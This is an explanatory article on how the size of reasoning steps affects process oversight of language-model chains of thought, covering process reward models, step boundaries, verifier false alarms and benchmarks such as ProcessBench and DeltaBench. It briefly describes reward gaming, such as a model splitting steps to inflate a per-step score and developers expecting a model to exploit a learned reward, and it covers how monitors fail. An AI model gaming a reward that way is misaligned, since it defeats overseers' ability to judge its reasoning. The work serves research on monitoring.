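# How the size of reasoning steps changes what process oversight can catch

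## What is a reasoning step, and who decides where it ends?

Process oversight means judging the steps by which a person or machine reached an answer, rather than only the answer. A teacher does this when marking the working in a mathematics exam. In artificial intelligence, it means checking the reasoning of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, during training or use. These models write text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and they do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate reasoning before answering. This written reasoning is called chain of thought, and an overseer can check it.

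A chain of thought is running text, sometimes thousands of words long, so anyone who wants to check it piece by piece must first decide what counts as a piece. A step is the stretch of reasoning that receives one judgement. It is defined by this use, not by its length or logic. *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that reason about images, likewise defines a step as the unit to which a reward attaches. A step boundary is the point where one step ends and the next begins. Granularity is the size of the steps, from coarse (few long steps) to fine (many short ones).

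### One wrong solution, cut three ways

A student solving 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 expands the bracket to get 3x − 2 = 2x + 5, subtracts 2x from both sides to get x − 2 = 5, and finishes with x = 7. The right answer is 11. The first line should have been 3x − 6 = 2x + 5, but the student multiplied only the x by 3 and not the −2.

| Size of step | Steps and verdicts | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
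| Whole solution | The solution ending in x = 7: wrong | Something went wrong somewhere |
| Line | 3x − 2 = 2x + 5: wrong<br>x − 2 = 5: right<br>x = 7: right | The mistake lies in expanding the bracket |
| Single operation | 3 × x = 3x: right<br>3 × (−2) = −2: wrong<br>3x − 2x = x: right<br>2x + 5 − 2x = 5: right<br>x − 2 + 2 = x: right<br>5 + 2 = 7: right | The 3 never reached the −2 |

The verdicts follow the convention that a step passes if it is correct given the problem and the steps before it. The line x − 2 = 5 is false when x is 11, but it passes because it follows from the line above, so only the expansion is marked as an error. Without this convention, all three lines would fail, and the reader would not know which one introduced the mistake.

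A marker who gives credit for the share of correct steps would give the solution in the table 0 if the whole solution counts as one step, 2/3 if each line does, and 5/6 if each operation does. The student did not write out the six operations separately. Whoever splits the first line into two multiplications has to reconstruct what the student did, or failed to do, and a different marker might reconstruct it differently.

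### Outcome rewards, process rewards and verifiers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and a training algorithm makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or the complete result. For example, it might be 1 for x = 11 and 0 for anything else. A process reward is given to individual steps. A verifier is any person, model or program that judges steps or whole solutions.

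Checking every step by hand is slow, so developers train models to do it. A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of a solution; its counterpart, the outcome reward model, scores the solution as a whole. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) puts the difference compactly. For a question $q$ and a solution $x$, an outcome reward model returns one probability, $p = \mathrm{ORM}(q, x)$, that the final answer is correct. A PRM returns a probability for each step $x_t$, given the question and the earlier steps:

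$$p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}],\, x_t)$$

A PRM predicts whether a step is correct, and its prediction can be wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts this with a programmatic check, which tests a step against a fixed specification.

PRMs also differ in what their scores measure. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scores for a step's own correctness from scores for its value, the chance that a solution continuing from there will succeed. Developers estimate value with rollouts, which are completions sampled from a partial solution. In the algebra example, the second line passes on correctness because it is correct given the first, but it fails on value because hardly any rollout from it will reach 11 unless the model goes back and corrects the slip.

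Step-level scores have three main uses. The first is training, where the evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that PRMs have no clear advantage in reinforcement learning and that outcome rewards sometimes do better. The second is choosing among several sampled answers, where the evidence for PRMs is stronger. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on the same solutions with either step labels or outcome labels, and the models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. The third is monitoring. In *TRACES* (2026), Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues attach a small classifier to a model as it writes. The classifier labels each step by type, such as recalling a definition or verifying a result, and halts the model once the labels shift from building an answer to rechecking it. On five standard benchmarks, this saved 20–50% of the tokens at comparable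 accuracy. The classifier doesn't judge whether steps are right, but it depends on step boundaries as much as a PRM does.

Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends partly on whether the overseer cares about the reasoning, as a teacher would, or only about the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) distinguishes final-answer error from trace error, meaning mistakes in the reasoning, whether or not the answer is correct. Outcome feedback was enough to reduce final-answer error and needed fewer labels, but low trace error required process feedback or an approximation of it.

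### The outcome reward as a process reward with one step

Outcome and process rewards look like rival methods, but formally they lie on one scale. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, define a PRM as a function that takes a solution $y$, a string of tokens, and returns a sequence of pairs, each made of a stretch of the solution and a reward for that stretch:

$$f(y) = \big((y_{:k_1}, r_0),\ (y_{k_1:k_2}, r_1),\ \dots,\ (y_{k_n:}, r_n)\big)$$

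The numbers $k_1, \dots, k_n$ are the step boundaries. Without them, only one pair remains, $f(y) = ((y, r))$, which gives the whole solution a single reward. This is an outcome reward model, which Sullivan and Koller call a trivial PRM. The definition also makes the boundaries part of the PRM's output, along with the scores, so two PRMs that assess all the mathematics identically can still differ because they divide a solution in different places.

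Boundaries can even arise without anyone choosing them. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same problem and rewards each according to how its outcome compares with the group's average. Sullivan and Koller prove that, under mild assumptions about how the algorithm averages and updates, this outcome reward is equivalent to a process reward whose steps are the stretches of text that several answers share from the beginning. The reward for each stretch is the average outcome of the answers that contain it. Suppose a model samples four solutions to the equation above and all four open with "3x −". Two continue with 6 and reach 11; two continue with 2 and reach 7. The shared opening gets a reward of 0.5, which equals the group's average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. Everything from the 6 onwards gets 1, and everything from the 2 onwards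 gets 0. The boundary therefore falls on the numeral where the student went wrong. If the four solutions had shared no opening, there would be no such steps, and the reward would be a plain outcome reward.

A single token is the opposite extreme from treating the whole solution as one step. He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, argue against using steps this small. A token rarely completes a piece of reasoning, and token boundaries depend on incidental details of spelling. For example, "but" may be a different token when it is capitalized or has a space in front, even though its function in the argument is the same.

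### Eight ways to place a boundary

Between those extremes, researchers and their tools place boundaries in at least eight ways:

- At line breaks. A rule starts a new step at every newline or, more often, at every blank line, which *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes as the practice of the vast majority of the literature.
- At the ends of sentences. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) cuts at closing punctuation and line breaks, and discards fragments shorter than ten characters.
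- After a fixed number of tokens, as in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which avoids any reliance on sentence ends or on signal words such as "wait" and "therefore".
- At explicit headings. He and Li tell the model to organise its reasoning under "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on.
- Where another model puts them. The instructions in *AbductionBench* (2026) tell that model to keep any numbering the text already has, and otherwise to count one inferential move as one step.
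- Where the writing model was uncertain about its next token. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) spreads the uncertain points evenly over the segments and reports better results than with fixed token counts.
- At tags that the writing model inserts as it goes, the method of *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026).
- At the units of a formal proof. In a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks proofs mechanically, these are the tactic, one command that transforms or closes the current goal, and the lemma, an intermediate statement with its own proof.

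Splitting at blank lines is popular because it takes no extra work and applies to any model's output, but it divides reasoning badly. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a passage about complex numbers in which the model put blank lines around its equations. One resulting step reads only "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", and the equation it introduces becomes the next step. A verifier has nothing to judge in the first step and too little context to judge the second. The paper's own method keeps the passage together as one step with one purpose. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) points out the opposite fault, which is that a single line with several sentences can run distinct steps together.

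A second model can split the text by meaning, but *Reasoning Jury* warns that it may split the same text differently on another run. It may also change the wording as it does so, leaving the verifier to judge text the original model never wrote. Aichberger and colleagues avoid changing the wording by splitting the text into fragments at punctuation and line breaks, then having a language model decide only which gaps between fragments are step boundaries. Where the boundaries fall still depends on that model's judgement.

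Dividing a solution by its headings works only if the model under oversight writes them. He and Li sampled 1,024 solutions from each of two small models. Qwen3-1.7B used the required headings in 99.6% of its solutions and Gemma-4-E2B-it in 75.4%. When the required headings are missing, the software looks for others, such as "Analysis" or "Conclusion", and if it finds no reliable cue, it keeps the remaining text as a single step. This sensibly avoids arbitrary cuts, but a solution that the software cannot divide gets one judgement for the whole. Process oversight then becomes as coarse as an outcome reward for the answers whose structure is hardest to see.

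### No agreed definition

Surveys of the field confirm that these practices follow no standard. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) conclude that researchers lack a principled way to say where a logical thought begins and ends. They find computer code the hardest case, because judging every line splits constructions that only make sense together, while judging every function loses most of the detail that made process rewards attractive. Liu and colleagues also list defining an atomic step among the difficulties of training a PRM. Belkhiter and colleagues reviewed the available methods, found no consensus, and chose paragraph breaks because most others had. The meaning of the word "step" also varies. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training methods assign credit, calls a reasoning step a "segment" and uses "step/turn" for a model's complete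 response or a full cycle of using a tool.

The resulting step counts are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues report averages of 7.1 and 13.4 steps per solution for two standard PRM test sets. He and Li's headings produced an average of 8.6 steps on problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition. Belkhiter and colleagues, using a different model that reasons at much greater length, counted about 469 steps per answer on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with an average of some 28 tokens per step. Part of that gap comes from longer reasoning and part from dividing it into smaller steps, and the two effects can't be separated using the step counts alone. A claim that a verifier is right about 90% of steps therefore means little without knowing how the steps were defined.

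Some developers have given up on process rewards partly for this reason. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the team behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, dropped process reward models early in the project. The team found it hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. It also expected the model to exploit a learned reward. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes trials that used sentence ends, newlines and explicit tags as step boundaries, on three sizes of model and two datasets. No trial gave a useful training signal. The boundaries may not have been the cause, since the researchers also struggled to find a suitable reward for each step.

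Step size affects four things in the student's algebra. The first is detection. A verifier checking the whole solution at once may overlook the slip (a miss), while one checking six operations separately has five chances to reject a correct one (a false alarm). The second is localisation, or how narrowly a verdict pins down the first error, whether to a page, a line or a single multiplication. The third is the amount of checking work, which rises with the number of judgements, whether a person or a machine makes them. The fourth is gaming. A model rewarded for the share of its steps that are correct could raise the score for the student's solution from 0 to 5/6 by splitting it into smaller steps, while still giving the wrong answer of 7.

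## Do finer steps make errors easier to find and locate?

A verifier can correctly reject a solution but misidentify the line that contains the error. In the algebra example, a marker who only compares final answers with an answer key detects the error, since 7 is not 11, but can't locate it.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested how well language models detect and locate errors in the same set of solutions. Three frontier models wrote 237 solutions in numbered steps to 79 hard physics questions, and 107 of the solutions contained an error. Eight language models then checked the solutions as monitors, without seeing the correct answers. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed, was 0.637, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They named the exact step of the first error in only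 26% of the faulty solutions. A rule that flags a solution whenever its final answer disagrees with the answer key has a balanced accuracy of 0.888, but it can't locate errors, and it passes all 24 solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

### What one verdict covers up

When a step contains several operations, the verifier judges them all together and can miss a faulty one among correct ones. An outcome reward is the extreme case because it gives one verdict on the whole solution. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions from a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and had another language model judge each step in light of the earlier ones. Their counts cover 997 of the solutions.

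| Final answer | Solutions | Steps | Steps at odds with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 388 | 1,928 | 350 wrong steps (18.2%) |
| Wrong | 609 | 3,252 | 1,622 right steps (49.9%) |

Training on final answers alone would reward those 350 wrong steps in solutions with right answers and penalise the 1,622 right steps in solutions with wrong ones. Half of the solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step. In another 18 solutions, the judge passed every step but the final answer was wrong, so either the judge missed an error or the solution left out something it needed. The percentages include the judge's mistakes, and some of the right steps in wrong solutions may be like the line x − 2 = 5, which is correct only given an earlier mistake.

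Human checks confirm that solutions with right answers often contain wrong steps, and more often on harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians check solutions by open models. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained an error on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on the hardest olympiad set.

A single verdict is even harder to give on long reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, built from 1,236 chains of thought averaging 4,418 tokens. Cutting the chains at blank lines gave more steps than people could reasonably label, many of them tiny or irrelevant to the argument. GPT-4 therefore grouped the steps into sections, each a separate sub-task, averaging 16 per chain. Annotators judged each section as a whole and, in faulty ones,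 also recorded the step where the error began.

DeltaBench scores a verifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sections that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong sections that get flagged). The best model in the 2025 tests, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 40.8%. Models that read a whole chain at once did markedly worse on chains of 4,000–7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000–3,000. PRMs, which scored one section at a time, did about as well on long chains as on short ones, but the best of them reached only 29.2% overall. The two groups differ in type of model as well as step size, so the comparison can at most suggest an effect of step size. PRMs did better at producing a shortlist. The best PRM's lowest-scoring section was faulty 49% of the time, and its five lowest-scoring sections included 83% of the faulty ones, counting at most five per chain. That shortlist would help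 a human reviewer with 16 sections to read, even when the lowest-scoring section is not faulty.

### When a step is too small to judge

Cutting the same chains more finely creates a different problem, because many of the pieces contain nothing to check. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, split 13 DeltaBench chains into 2,030 sentences and found a checkable claim in only 1,171 of them. The rest were plans, asides and remarks such as "This seems reasonable". Their annotators also marked errors that the model later corrected, which DeltaBench's section labels leave out, so changing the unit also changed what counted as an error.

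With a prompt written for sentence-level checking, GPT-5 judged these sentences with a precision of 43% and a recall of 66%. With DeltaBench's section-level prompt, minimally adapted to sentences, both fell to about 5% or less on the same text, so instructions designed for one step size can fail almost completely at another. Chen and colleagues' own system, which combines web searches with a logic solver, raised recall to 80%, but its precision was 31%, so about two in three of its alarms were false. The solver rejects a sentence if it relies on any unstated assumption, however minor, and ordinary prose is full of those. The sample was small, at thirteen chains.

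A fragment can also contain a claim that is impossible to judge on its own. Whether "So the remaining angle is 40°" is right depends on a triangle described three sentences earlier. A verifier that lacks the description has to guess, and will miss errors if it is lenient or raise false alarms if it is strict.

### How false alarms add up

Even a good verifier runs into trouble with enough steps. Let α be the chance that it wrongly rejects a correct step. If its mistakes are independent, a fully correct solution of $n$ steps survives every check with probability

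$$P(\text{passes}) = (1-\alpha)^n$$

With α at 2%, the probability is 0.82 for 10 checks, about 0.5 for 34, and 0.05 for 150. Search methods that call a verifier repeatedly on the same solution also multiply the number of checks.

Finer steps needn't make a correct solution more likely to be flagged if each step is easier to judge. Cutting 10 steps into 150 leaves the probability that a correct solution passes every check at 0.82, provided that the false-alarm rate per step falls from 2% to about 0.13%, in proportion to the fifteenfold rise in checks. Whether it falls that far is an empirical question, and it could well rise for fragments that have lost their context.

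False alarms damage localisation too. Suppose the first error is at step $k$ and the verifier misses a wrong step with probability β. It names the right step only if it accepts the $k-1$ correct steps before it and then catches the error:

$$P(\text{exact}) = (1-\alpha)^{k-1}(1-\beta)$$

With α at 2% and β at 10%, this gives 0.83 for an error at step 5 and 0.20 for an error at step 75. In the longer case, the verifier raises a false alarm before reaching the error more than three quarters of the time. It would score well on detection because it flags nearly every faulty solution, but it would also flag nearly every long correct one.

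The independence assumption often fails because a verifier's mistakes tend to share a cause. For example, a verifier might misread the notation in one solution out of ten, reject 20% of the correct steps in those solutions, and raise no false alarms elsewhere. Its average false-alarm rate would still be 2%, but a correct 150-step solution would pass with probability 0.90, rather than the 0.05 expected under independence. Clustering also makes real errors harder to catch, because a verifier that has accepted a mistaken idea doesn't get ten separate chances to catch it when the passage containing it is divided into ten steps.

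There is some evidence of such shared causes. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write out a check of each step before giving a verdict. They found a signal of the coming verdict in the model's internal state at the blank line before each check, and the written check often just justified a verdict the model was already likely to give. Adding a fixed vector to that state made the verifier stricter or more lenient. Stricter settings caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how strongly the verifier's mistakes cluster within a solution, but a general tendency to accept or reject would produce clusters.

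Yeadon and colleagues tried step-by-step checking on their physics solutions. Each monitor saw the solution one step at a time, with later steps hidden, and a single rejection flagged the whole solution. Average balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.637 to 0.614, and exact localisation fell from 26% to 20%. The monitors missed 42% of faulty solutions, up from 38%, which accounts for the lower accuracy. Hiding the later steps may explain the extra misses, since a mistake is often easier to recognise once its consequences appear. The published figures imply that false alarms did not increase, with the monitors passing about 65% of sound solutions either way. However, these solutions were short, with a median of 10 to 12.5 steps among the faulty ones, and the accumulation of false alarms becomes severe only in longer solutions.

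Models varied widely around these averages. Under step-by-step checking, Claude Fable 5 passed 96.7% of sound solutions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 17.8%. If each solution had ten steps and false alarms were independent across steps, those pass rates would correspond to false-alarm rates of about 0.3% and 16% per step.

### How ProcessBench scores the first error

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. A verifier has to return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. If $a$ is the share of faulty solutions in which it names the exact step, and $c$ is the share of correct solutions that it passes, its score is

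$$F_1 = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

A verifier scores zero if it passes every solution or flags every solution. It also gets no credit for recognising that a solution is faulty but naming the wrong step, so the score measures how well it locates errors more than how well it detects them.

Zheng and colleagues standardized the step boundaries before errors were labeled, because blank lines divided some solutions too finely and others too coarsely. They removed all line breaks and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones between logically complete steps. This reformatting altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team discarded any solution whose final answer had changed. The resulting solutions average between 5 and 9 steps. Standardizing the steps makes the labels consistent but removes the variation in step size that occurs in ordinary use, so a ProcessBench score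 measures performance on short solutions with cleanly separated steps.

In the original 2024 tests, general language models with suitable instructions beat most purpose-built PRMs. PRMs have improved slowly since then. In a September 2026 comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a model from early 2025, still beats the other PRMs overall, although the paper's new method beats it by 4.2% on one of the four problem sets. General models have improved faster. Zhou and colleagues cite results in which Qwen3 models judge steps better than the far larger 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. On the grade-school problems, the best combination published in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pairs the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 with a step-by-step method called PRO. Its F1, calculated from its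 accuracies, is 87%.

### Experts disagree about the first error too

These scores depend on each faulty solution having one identifiable first error. Zheng and colleagues gave every solution to three experts and added up to two more until three agreed on the same step. They discarded about 30% of solutions because too few experts agreed. On the hardest problems they kept, the first three experts agreed on only 48% of the faulty solutions. Removing the disputed solutions makes errors in the benchmark easier to locate than errors in the reasoning that overseers would check in practice.

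Disagreement was even more common in the physics solutions. Yeadon and colleagues compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two language models. The two sets agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time. Where both named a faulty step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time, and the lead author adjudicated the rest. In a pilot with six human annotators, pairs agreed on the exact step 43% of the time and came within one step of each other 64% of the time. Often, either of two neighbouring steps could reasonably be called the first error, such as when one presented a formula that didn't apply and the next put numbers into it. The models were told to write one logical operation per step, and steps this fine allow many such disputes.

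When Yeadon and colleagues also counted flags that missed the error by one step as correct, the monitors' average hit rate rose by 11 percentage points. The hit rate for randomly placed flags rose by 14 points, because a wider target is easier to hit by chance. After a correction for chance, the monitors' skill was 0.20 under both rules, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they were not narrowly missing the right step. Merging neighbouring steps also widens the target, so it would raise a localisation score without making the verifier better at finding errors.

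Showing the monitors the correct answer changed where their flags landed:

| Outcome on faulty solutions | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No error flagged | 38% | 17% |
| Flag before the first error | 15% | 11% |
| Flag after the first error | 21% | 35% |

The monitors missed far fewer faulty solutions and located more errors exactly, but they also flagged errors late much more often. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the monitors worked backwards from the wrong conclusion, though their design can't establish this. In a second experiment, the share of faulty solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower when the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the certified correct one than when they showed the true answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had located the first error exactly while the answer was hidden. When shown the false answer, the same monitor passed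 98 of those solutions as sound. Fine steps offer little protection if the verifier's judgment of each step depends on whether it trusts the final answer.

### Choosing what the verifier sees with each step

A small step can be judged if the verifier also gets the right context, so step size and context have to be set together. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, keep the steps as they are and reduce the context to each step's premises, meaning the earlier steps that it actually relies on. Irrelevant text is known to distract language models, and most earlier steps are irrelevant to any given one. If $\mathcal{F}$ is 1 when a verifier can confirm a step and 0 otherwise, the premises $\mathcal{P}_i$ of step $s_i$ satisfy

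$$\mathcal{F}(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i) = 1, \qquad \mathcal{F}(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in \mathcal{P}_i$$

In words, the premises are enough to confirm the step, and removing any one of them makes confirmation impossible.

The method, PARC, has a language model list the premises of each step, check the step's calculation in isolation, and then check its logic against those premises alone. A program follows the links between steps to find those that are sound in themselves but rest on a faulty premise. Mukherjee and colleagues call these accumulation errors, and call steps that are themselves wrong native errors. In the algebra example, the faulty expansion is a native error and x − 2 = 5 is an accumulation error. PARC's accuracy in identifying errors was 6 to 16 percentage points higher than when the verifier was shown everything written so far.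 The steps were the same size in both cases, so the gain came from how the verifier checked them.

Finding the premises is the weak point, because a sound step looks unsupported if one is missing. The better open models found at least 90% of premises on the test problems. At 90%, a step with three premises would have all of them about 73% of the time if the omissions were independent.

In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes very small steps brittle in ordinary prose. Their method arranges a solution as a graph, with an arrow from each statement to those that depend on it. It checks every premise before the conclusions that rely on it and stops at the first failure. For formal calculations, each unit can be a single operation checked against its direct premises. For loosely written reasoning, Fang and colleagues group statements into blocks, such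 as paragraphs, and give the verifier everything it has already accepted. Each block has to be a complete logical unit. If one block contains the entire solution, the method checks the whole solution at once.

Wang and colleagues ran both methods with the same four language models on 400 grade-school solutions from ProcessBench. Paragraph-sized blocks did better than PARC with every model at locating first errors and at passing correct solutions. With Qwen2.5-32B, blocks located 68% of first errors and passed 95% of correct solutions, compared with 58% and 84% for PARC. On a set of medical reasoning problems, each method located more errors than the other with two of the four models. More context seems the safer choice for short mathematical prose, but these results don't support it as a general rule.

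### Where an error arises and where it shows

The methods so far all judge a step by what comes before it. Wang and colleagues point out that this can locate an error at too late a step, because a wrong step may look acceptable until something later exposes it. They distinguish an error's origin, the step that introduces it, from its exposure, the step where it becomes visible.

In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, the question is what damages the insulin-producing beta cells of a ten-year-old with newly diagnosed diabetes. Step 2 of the solution makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 describe the immune system's role accurately, but step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", an obvious error, since furosemide is a drug. Graph of Verification located the error at step 5, while Wang and colleagues' method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), located it at step 2.

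PRO asks two questions about each step $b_i$. The incoming check $I_i$ is 1 if the problem and the earlier steps support the step, and 0 otherwise. The outgoing check $O_i$ is 1 if the step gives a valid basis for the next one, $b_{i+1}$. An ordinary verifier working forwards stops at the first failed incoming check, while PRO also takes notice of failed outgoing checks:

$$\tau_{\text{seq}} = \min\{i : I_i = 0\}, \qquad \tau_\star = \min\{i : I_i = 0 \ \text{or}\ O_i = 0\}$$

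If no check fails, the value is infinite. The last step has no successor, so it passes the outgoing check automatically.

Wang and colleagues prove that $\tau_\star \le \tau_{\text{seq}}$, and that the inequality is sometimes strict. Looking ahead can never delay the alarm, because it only adds ways for a step to fail. It brings the alarm forward whenever a step passes its incoming check but doesn't support what follows. They also prove that no rule based on incoming checks alone can always recover $\tau_\star$. For example, two solutions can both pass every incoming check, while the first step fails its outgoing check in one solution and no step does in the other. Their incoming checks are then identical, but $\tau_\star$ is 1 for one solution and infinite for the other.

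Both results follow almost directly from the definitions and assume ideal checks. They show that looking ahead can raise an alarm sooner, but not that the alarm marks the step where the error began, or even that there is an error. The outgoing check uses only the problem and two neighbouring steps, so a sound step could fail if the next step draws on something from five lines earlier.

When a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, PRO therefore splits that step and the next one into smaller units and checks the passage again. If the smaller units fit together, PRO no longer flags an error. It leaves all other steps at their original size, which avoids most of the extra checks that splitting every step would require.

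An alarm that survives still marks only the step where the error became visible, which may not be where it began. To find the origin, PRO has a language model propose up to five candidate steps, and it always includes the step that raised the alarm. It rewrites each candidate and tests whether the repair removes the inconsistency. It then ranks the candidates using those results and the order of the steps, and picks one as the origin.

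Wang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, using Qwen2.5-32B on the grade-school solutions:

| Version of PRO | First errors located | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts removed | 56.3% | 68.6% |
| Without the outgoing check | 58.9% | 69.3% |
| Without refinement | 50.7% | 64.5% |
| Without candidate ranking | 44.9% | 57.8% |
| Complete | 68.1% | 79.1% |

Removing the outgoing check from the complete system lowers F1 by nearly ten points, and without refinement the system does worse than with none of the three parts. The outgoing check evidently raises many doubtful alarms, which need refinement to be useful. Candidate ranking matters most of the three. These results favour selectively refining ambiguous passages over leaving them coarse, but no version tested refined every step. On this model, Graph of Verification located exactly the same share of first errors as PRO and had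 a marginally higher F1 (79.3%), so the results don't show that PRO's added complexity was worthwhile here.

PRO has a clearer advantage on longer chains of dependence. In an artificial arithmetic task, Wang and colleagues varied the depth of the reasoning with a size parameter $N$ and corrupted half of the solutions. With Llama 3.3 70B as the verifier, the scores were:

| Size | Graph of Verification | PRO |
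|---|---|---|
| $N = 2$ | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| $N = 4$ | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| $N = 6$ | 72.3% | 79.8% |
| $N = 8$ | 46.6% | 56.5% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the widening gap to the growing distance between where an error starts and where it shows up. That fits their theory, but larger problems presumably also need more checks, so accumulating false alarms may contribute to the gap. PRO loses 42 points between the smallest and largest problems, so tracing errors back to their origin reduces the effect of depth but doesn't eliminate it.

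### Do stronger verifiers still gain from smaller steps?

If whole-solution checking fails because a model can't keep track of everything at once, a stronger model should need less help from decomposition. Wang and colleagues' results on the grade-school solutions allow a rough test:

| Verifier | First errors located, whole solution | First errors located, PRO | Correct solutions passed, whole solution | Correct solutions passed, PRO |
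|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 68.1% | 98.5% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | 76.8% | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6% | 70.5% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.7% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 95.3% |

The gain in located errors shrinks from 22 points for the weakest whole-solution checker to nothing for the strongest, DeepSeek-V3.2. Decomposition still helps DeepSeek-V3.2 by reducing false alarms. It rejects one in five correct solutions when it reads them whole, but only about one in twenty with PRO. More checks can produce fewer false alarms, contrary to what the false-alarm arithmetic might suggest, if each check is easier and a second look removes doubtful rejections.

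The comparison is flawed because the whole-solution figures come from ProcessBench's public leaderboard, not from matched runs. The medical comparison doesn't have this flaw. On the medical problems, the gain in located errors was 22 points for Qwen2.5-32B, 11 for Qwen2.5-72B and 16 for Llama, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 3. Llama was the weakest whole-solution checker on these problems but gained less than Qwen2.5-32B, so the gain did not shrink steadily with strength. DeepSeek-V3.2 again passed more correct solutions under PRO (49%, compared with 33%), while the other three passed fewer.

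Part of the pattern also arises because a verifier that already locates most errors has less room to improve. None of the four models is close to the current frontier, and the grade-school solutions average only about five steps. A frontier model may gain nothing from decomposition at that length but still need it for a chain of several hundred steps. Neither whole-solution checking nor PRO has had a comparable test on chains that long.

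## Which faults lie in no single step?

Checking a solution piece by piece relies on a rule that turns verdicts on steps into a verdict on the whole. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, write out the usual one. Let $V(s_i \mid P, s_{1:i-1})$ be 1 if step $s_i$ follows from the problem $P$ and the earlier steps, and 0 if it doesn't. A solution $S$ of $n$ steps is then correct if and only if every step is:

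$$\text{Correct}(S \mid P) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} V(s_i \mid P, s_{1:i-1})$$

The rule holds if the last step states exactly what the problem asked for and every check establishes that the step follows. Written reasoning rarely guarantees either condition. A case may be missing, two steps may conflict, or a chain of correct steps may reach a conclusion the problem didn't ask for. Splitting such a solution into smaller steps mostly gives the verifier more correct steps to approve.

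### Missing cases and contradictions

A proof of the false claim that x² ≥ x for every real number x might say that if x ≥ 1, multiplying both sides by x gives x² ≥ x, and that if x ≤ 0, then x² ≥ 0 ≥ x. Both steps are correct, but the proof omits the numbers between 0 and 1, where the claim fails (the square of 1/2 is 1/4). A strict verifier can reject a final line such as "so x² ≥ x in every case", because the two cases don't cover every number, but it has no line to reject if the proof stops after the second case.

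Omissions like this turn up in the work of strong models. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps from 200 solutions that leading models of 2025 wrote to olympiad-level problems. The annotators failed any step without sufficient support, even if its statement was true. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases about a number α = m + β but treated only the case where m is odd and β is at least 2/3. The annotators failed the step because it ignored the case where m is even and β is below 1/3. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model acting as verifier, passed it. It also passed a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at one point and then used it as if it held everywhere. A step-level check can therefore catch an omission if some step depends on the missing part and the verifier checks what that step needs.

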